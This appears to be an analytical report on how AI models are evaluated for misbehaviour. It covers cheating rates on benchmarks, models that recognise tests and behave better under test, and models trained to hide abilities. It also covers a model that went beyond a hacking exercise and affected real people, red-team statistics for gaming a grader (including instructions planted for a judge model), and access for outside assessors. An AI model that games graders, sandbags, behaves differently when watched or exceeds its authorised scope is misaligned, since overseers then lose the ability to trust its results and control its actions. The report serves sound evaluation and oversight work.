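| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
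| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, a single one can change the average a good deal. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, about the same as Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the test easily separates it from Gemini 3.8 Flash but not clearly from Gemini 4 Neon.

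Tests with other tasks give other rates. In July 2026, AISI published results for five models on hacking exercises. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that the share of runs in which a model tried to cheat ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems outside the exercise. On the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which gives agents multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, rates for 13 models ranged from 0% to 13.9%.

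*OpenAI與Anthropic新模型評測出爐 複雜任務作弊率大降至5%以下* (何, 2026) reports that Gray Swan recommends keeping the cheating rate close to zero because an agent may go through thousands of checks a day. At 0.8%, an agent would cheat about eight times in 1,000 tasks like those in the test. It would cheat less often in everyday work if that work offered fewer opportunities.

Testers can also miss cheating. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of the five models AISI tested would not admit to cheating when asked. AISI also read the models' written reasoning, which did not reveal every case. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by a research institute that campaigns on AI risk, cites a finding from the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* that 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale. Reading the reasoning is therefore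 worthwhile, but more than a quarter of the episodes had no such rationale. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* instead plants loopholes whose use a program can detect, although this doesn't help with loopholes that nobody planted.

Gray Swan warns that cheating on unimportant tasks points to larger problems when more is at stake, a warning that TechRadar used as its headline on 6 December (Cawley, 2026). Faisal cites some evidence for the link. In research that Anthropic published in August, models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. But we can't infer from this how much more dangerous a model with a 4% rate is than one with a 1% rate.

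### Better behaviour or better recognition

The newer models in the table generally cheat less than older ones from the same developer. They may have become more honest, or better at recognising tests. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to separate these explanations with a honeypot, a task that contains a deliberate temptation to cheat. Some prompts began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

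| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

If Fable 5.2 recognised a test without being told, testers could measure a rate of 7% when the rate in use was closer to 34%. The sentence may also have worked as a reminder to follow the rules, but it hardly changed Fable 5.1's behaviour.

On a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, even though the two models tied in Gray Swan's test. peralice then gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, and the model exploited the flaw. peralice therefore suggests that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 and has improved mainly on honeypots. This suggestion rests on a single ordinary task. The comparison in the table comes from one honeypot and one sentence,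 chosen because a similar change had seemed revealing before. peralice calls the results very tentative.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise with live internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models recognised the test. The results would be good under either explanation, so repeating the test would not settle the disagreement.

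Developers now acknowledge this limitation in their safety documents. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model stayed within its authorised scope better than before. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as another OpenAI model, Sol. The card also discusses how such results reveal less about behaviour elsewhere when a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that Anthropic's models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

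Simulations based on real work are probably harder for a model to recognise as tests than invented temptations are. But having many such tasks is reassuring only if the model doesn't recognise them all in the same way.

### One decision behind a thousand answers

Suppose a model is equally likely to be sound or to have a hidden flaw. A sound model gives a clean result on every item. A flawed model shows its flaw on a share p of the items, unless it recognises the test, in which case it behaves well throughout. If d is the chance that a flawed model recognises the test, the likelihood ratio for n clean items is

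Λ = d + (1 − d)(1 − p)^n

However large n is, Λ never falls below d. With p at 1%, the chance that the model has a flaw changes as follows.

| Chance that a flawed model recognises the test (d) | After 1 clean item | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 49.7% | 26.8% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 49.9% | 40.6% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 50.0% | 48.4% | 47.4% |

If nothing gives the test away, 1,000 clean items almost rule out the flaw. If a flawed model would recognise the test 90% of the time and hide its flaw, the same 1,000 items barely change the odds. If that model would otherwise show its flaw on every item, the first clean item lowers the chance of a flaw from 50% to 47%, and the next 999 add nothing. All the answers depend on whether the model recognises the test, so the whole test counts as one trial, as a family of perfectly correlated prompts does.

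Kaur makes a more general version of this argument. If a model that suspects a test adopts one policy for all of it, the results depend on the model's true state only through that policy. By the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, the results then can't contain more information about the model's safety than the policy itself does, however many tests the team combines. If safe and unsafe models would adopt the same policy, the results provide no information about whether the model is safe.

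Kaur argues this in one paragraph, without stating a theorem. The two theorems she proves, on what a clean benchmark can rule out, assume roughly independent trials. The inequality is proven, but she doesn't show that real models adopt a single policy. She lists this among the paper's limitations, noting that the argument alone doesn't prove that the limits become stricter.

It matters a lot whether the model recognises a test as a whole or item by item. Suppose a flawed model has a 90% chance of recognising each item separately, and shows its flaw on 1% of the items it doesn't recognise. It then shows the flaw on one item in 1,000, and 1,000 clean items lower the chance of a flaw from 50% to 27%. If the model instead has a 90% chance of recognising the whole test, they lower it only to 47%. A team can therefore learn more from several tests that look different, preferably ones based on real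 work, than from one much longer test, as long as the model doesn't recognise all of them.

The limit also doesn't apply to evidence that doesn't depend on how the model behaves in the test. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* combines test results with arguments based on how the company trained its models and on its experience with earlier ones. Training records don't change when a model recognises a test. Experience with earlier models is less independent, since much of it may come from tests those models recognised.

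### Models trained to hide an ability

Testers can check how well they detect concealment by creating it themselves. They start with a model that has a known ability, such as solving most of a set of hacking exercises, and train some copies to fail those exercises under test conditions. Other testers examine a mix of altered and ordinary copies without knowing which are which. Their detection rate is the share of altered copies that they identify or whose hidden ability they bring out, and their false alarm rate is the share of ordinary copies that they flag as altered.

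Laboratories almost never publish their detection rates, so there is no standard one. If testers in a small study detected nine of ten altered copies, the true rate could be as low as 61% at 95% confidence. That calculation also treats the copies as independent. If the researchers made all ten in the same way, the result applies mainly to that way of hiding an ability.

Detection may be harder in a model that nobody designed for such a study. The researchers know which ability is missing and can check when it returns, while the testers of a new model may not know what to look for. Brief extra training may also produce simpler concealment than the kind that develops over a model's whole training. Kaur adds that the real model may recognise the test when the reference model does not. The detection rate measured on the reference model is then too high, as it is when planted flaws are easier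 to find than real ones.

The error can also go the other way, because a skilled designer may create concealment that is harder to find than any that would arise by accident. Failing to detect it would make the testers look worse than they are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* draws on related experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, but concludes from it only that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Its overall claim that such misalignment is "very unlikely" also depends on other evidence.

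### METR's verdict on Anthropic's report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, faced these difficulties in October 2026 when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the risk report, notes that the company had previously rated this risk "very low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them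 to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers thus agreed with the conclusion but not that the alignment tests had established it. Limited ability is a reasonable ground for the conclusion, since a model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is less dangerous whatever it would choose to do. But ability tests also depend partly on how a model performs, and a model could deliberately underperform. Anthropic's report therefore argues separately that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and lists the possibility as a limitation.

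The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was also fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have removed passages or blocked publication. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say the company's feedback did not change their conclusions.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found that some of Anthropic's conclusions might be overconfident and that part of the reassurance came from the models' limited capabilities. METR (2026) reviewed a later report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. An earlier METR draft (2026) disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were, partly because the model might have recognised them as tests.

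A safety argument based on a model's limited ability becomes weaker as models improve, even if no test result gets worse. In November 2026, METR published a second review, which covered the section of Anthropic's report on AI systems that automate AI research. This time Anthropic gave METR extensive private data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

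## Recording the decision and reopening the search

Suppose a company tests whether its AI agents leave confidential files alone while they do office work. A script checks which files an agent opened, and a judge model reads the agent's final report for confidential details. The company plans to release agents that pass, so its red team first tries to game the evaluation. Before the first attack, the team writes down its claim that an attacker who can read the grader and spend $5,000 succeeds in fewer than one in 20 campaigns. It also commits to running 60 campaigns before giving a verdict.

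### Four results and one verdict

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Main search, by an automated attacker built on model A | 0 successes in 60 campaigns |
| Same attacker, on 20 graders with one planted flaw each | 18 flaws found |
| Coverage grid | one empty row: instructions planted for the judge model |
| Held-out attacker, built on the stronger model B | 2 successes in 20 campaigns |

The main search alone would let the team stop. Sixty independent failures give a 95% upper bound of 4.9% on the attacker's success rate, just under the claimed 5%. But the plan left almost no margin. If two of the campaigns had crashed before making an attempt, the other 58 would have given a bound of 5.03%, and the team could not have made its claim.

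The attacker usually finds a planted flaw, but the team still needs to know why it recorded only 18 of the 20. If the attacker never found the other two, the main result stands, because the claim is about how often this particular attacker succeeds. If the attacker exploited them but the reviewers didn't notice, the reviewers may also have missed one success in ten in the main search. The bound would then rise to 5.4%, and the team would need 66 failed campaigns instead of 60.

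The 60 failures are not evidence that an attacker who starts in the empty row, by slipping instructions to the judge model, would also fail. The team can still run extra campaigns there, since the results can only count against the claim.

The result from the held-out attacker changes the decision. That attacker can read the grader and spends $5,000, so the claim as written covers it. The team has to show that the attacker's true success rate is below 5%, but with two successes in 20 campaigns, the upper bound is 28%. The result doesn't prove that the rate is above 5% either, since an attacker with a rate of exactly 5% would succeed at least twice in 20 campaigns 26% of the time. Combining the two searches doesn't help, because the upper bound for two successes in 80 campaigns is still 7.7%, and the combined rate of 2.5% would describe a mixture of two quite different attackers.

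Which attacker matters depends on how the company will use the scores. If it plans to release agents as capable as model B, those agents might find the same exploits, so the team can't stop yet. For now, the results justify only a narrower verdict:

> With 95% confidence, an automated attacker built on model A that can read the grader and spend $5,000 games version 1.0 of this evaluation in fewer than one in 20 campaigns. This limit does not apply to stronger attackers, and one built on model B succeeded in two of 20 campaigns. Nobody has tested whether an agent can plant instructions for the judge model. A pass is not enough evidence to release an agent as capable as model B.

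The team should then repair the two exploits, freeze the result as version 1.1 and start counting again from zero. The attacker built on model B can now run the main search, and 59 failed campaigns would support the original claim for it at a cost of up to $295,000. The team will then need a new held-out attacker.

The team should also check whether either exploit belongs in the empty row. If so, the first attacker may have missed that exploit only because it never searched there. If both exploits belong in rows that the first attacker had searched, that attacker was probably too weak, and more campaigns of the same kind would have wasted money.

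### The record behind a verdict

Readers can check a verdict only if they know how the team reached it. A record for the example could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evaluation | version 1.0, frozen before the first campaign |
| Attacker | automated, built on model A |
| Access | task text, grader's source code and judge model's instructions |
| Budget | $5,000 per campaign |
| Trial unit | one campaign from a fresh start, with nothing carried over |
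| Stopping rule | 60 campaigns, fixed in advance |
| Counts | 60 completed campaigns, 0 confirmed exploits |
| Sensitivity | 18 of 20 planted flaws found (95% lower bound: 72%) |
| Stronger attacker | built on model B, 2 successes in 20 campaigns |
| Untested areas | instructions planted for the judge model |
| Claim allowed | below one in 20, for the attacker built on model A only |
| Expiry | after six months, or sooner if a listed event occurs |
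| Decision | who gave the verdict, and any stake they have in the release |

Kaur proposes a similar template for red-team results that find no harm, with 22 fields for each category of harm. The record above would be better with some of these fields, such as the odds of a flaw before the search, the relative severity of the two possible errors, and how often the procedure reports a success against an acceptable model. A team whose evaluation faces determined attackers also needs fields for the attacker's budget, the person who decided, and the date when the verdict expires, which Kaur's template lacks.

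Kaur's claim that laboratories already hold all the data the template requires seems optimistic. She also says that the rate of success against an acceptable model is hard to estimate, and a laboratory that has never run a positive control has no sensitivity to report. Any laboratory that has run a test does know how many trials it ran and how many produced harm, but in a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result reported with both exact counts. Without them, a reader can't calculate even the simplest upper bound. None of the documents reported how far the trials depended on one another.

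A record should also give the dates of the work and say whether any information was withheld from readers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside four companies, gives its assessment window at the start as 16 February to 16 March 2026. It also states there that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

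### When the verdict expires

A verdict applies to one version of an evaluation and one kind of attacker, so it should lapse when either changes. The record can list the events that reopen the search, so nobody has to argue for reopening it after a release date has been set.

- A stronger model becomes available to attackers. Falling prices have a similar effect, because $5,000 will buy a longer search next year if computing gets cheaper.
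- The grader or its environment changes. This includes changes that the team did not make itself, such as an update to the judge model by the company that supplies it.
- The tasks become public, so developers can train on them and many more people can attack the evaluation. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep some test material under controlled access.
- Someone discovers a new class of exploit, which adds an empty row to the coverage grid.

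The fixed expiry date guards against changes that nobody notices. Six months is a judgement call, and a team that updates its evaluation weekly may want a shorter period.

### Tests that weaken without failing

Software fuzzing provides good evidence that a test can weaken while it still seems to work. A fuzzer needs a harness, a small program that passes its inputs to the software under test. Developers often write the harness once and then keep changing the software. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling and colleagues, 2026) followed 342 projects on OSS-Fuzz and 9,609 versions of their harnesses.

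When nobody updated a harness, its code coverage fell only slightly on average, and the rate of finding bugs stayed fairly stable. But about 5% of fuzz targets (the entry points through which a fuzzer reaches the software) lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update, and that share grew over time. The coverage averages leave out harnesses that had stopped working entirely. In the projects studied, 18% of daily coverage reports were missing, mostly because of broken builds.

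A partial breakdown may be harder to notice than a complete one. cURL is a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. At the end of 2022, its OSS-Fuzz set-up could no longer build OpenSSL, the encryption library it relied on. Some fuzz targets still worked, so fuzzing continued, and the developers did not notice the loss of coverage. The fuzzing was largely ineffective for about a year, until they fixed the problem in early 2024.

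When a coverage measurement ran out of memory or time, OSS-Fuzz ignored the error, published the partial result and reported the measurement as successful. One harness for Sudo, a program that controls administrator rights, fell from about 12,000 saved test inputs to 21. Görz and colleagues have since worked with the OSS-Fuzz team to correct this.

A coverage figure can also fall when the test has not weakened, so a drop is only a reason to investigate. In 47 of the 322 cases the researchers examined, the coverage report included code from outside the project. The coverage of one 255-line project dropped by 93% when its report began to include about 42,000 lines from other libraries.

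Red teams can run into the same problem. If an attacker's account expires or one of its tools no longer installs, every campaign will fail and the log will make the grader look secure. The team can guard against this by keeping an unrepaired copy of the grader and replaying a stored exploit against it. If the exploit no longer works, something in the attack set-up has probably broken.

Replaying old exploits doesn't test whether the attacker can still find new ones. Görz and colleagues describe a similar problem in which a fuzzer's original inputs cover 80% of a program, but the program rejects every new input the fuzzer creates. Coverage is high even though the search has effectively stopped. A red team should therefore also repeat some of its searches for planted flaws, using flaws the attacker hasn't seen.

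The researchers added automatic warnings for fuzz targets that disappear, measurements that end in errors, and coverage that falls more than 5% below its highest level in the past 30 days. At the end of July 2025, 38 of the 179 projects analysed had at least one warning. A red team could set similar warnings for a rise in timeouts or a sudden drop in campaign length. These warnings show only whether the search still works. If the grader has changed, the team still needs to run a new set of campaigns before it can renew the verdict.

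### Who decides that the search is over

In the example, each further campaign costs the company up to $5,000, may delay a release and can turn up a flaw that delays it further. The company therefore has a strong interest in stopping, even if everyone involved is honest. A stopping rule written in advance helps, but someone still has to decide whether a reported exploit counts and whether a change to the grader is big enough to reopen the search. Kaur argues that better methods can't remove this conflict of interest, and that independent evaluators should judge whether a test can support the developer's claim.

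The company can stop funding the search whenever it likes, but someone with no stake in the release should decide what the results show. For example, if the company ended the search after 40 failed campaigns, that person would report an upper bound of 7.2% and would not claim a bound of one in 20 (5%).

Outside reviewers sometimes reach a different conclusion from the developer. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded in its original review that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim.

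### What outside assessors may see and publish

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced terms for outside assessors who work within the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says a team from METR has begun to receive employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the six team members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors.

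OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the rules for what that team can publish. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception.

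| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company can redact | narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | no veto by Anthropic | remarks by staff need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence | no results on internal-only models |
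| What the assessor can say about the limits | whether it considers a redaction justified | how redactions affect its conclusions | which requests OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions |

Under terms like Transluce's, the public might not see the most important number in the worked example. If model B were an internal-only model, the assessor probably couldn't publish its two successes in 20 campaigns. The public might then see only the 60 failures, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would get the unredacted report. OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access, so it could in principle keep its weakest evaluations out of the review. Transluce could report the refusal but not what the missing evaluations would have shown.

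An assessor who arrives after a red team has finished may not be able to tell whether the team discarded awkward campaigns or changed its definition of success. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that tests of a finished model miss problems that arise earlier in its development.

Good access doesn't make an assessor independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR is funded by donations and has a policy of disclosing conflicts of interest that it can't remove, but it also receives model access and computing credits from the companies it assesses. Its critical reviews show that it is willing to disagree with Anthropic, but they don't answer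 the objection about authority. Under the announced terms, METR can criticise a decision to stop, but Anthropic still makes that decision.

Other people may also be unable to check the assessor's work. In November 2026, the chair of a UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about redactions in METR's report on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not provide the unredacted report because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

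In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgements that outsiders can't examine. She also points out that companies rarely make claims precise enough for anyone to verify. A record like the one above would help with both problems, and most of it could be public. A company may need to keep an exploit secret until it fixes the flaw, but it can publish the number of campaigns, the number of successes and the areas that nobody tested without revealing how the exploit works.
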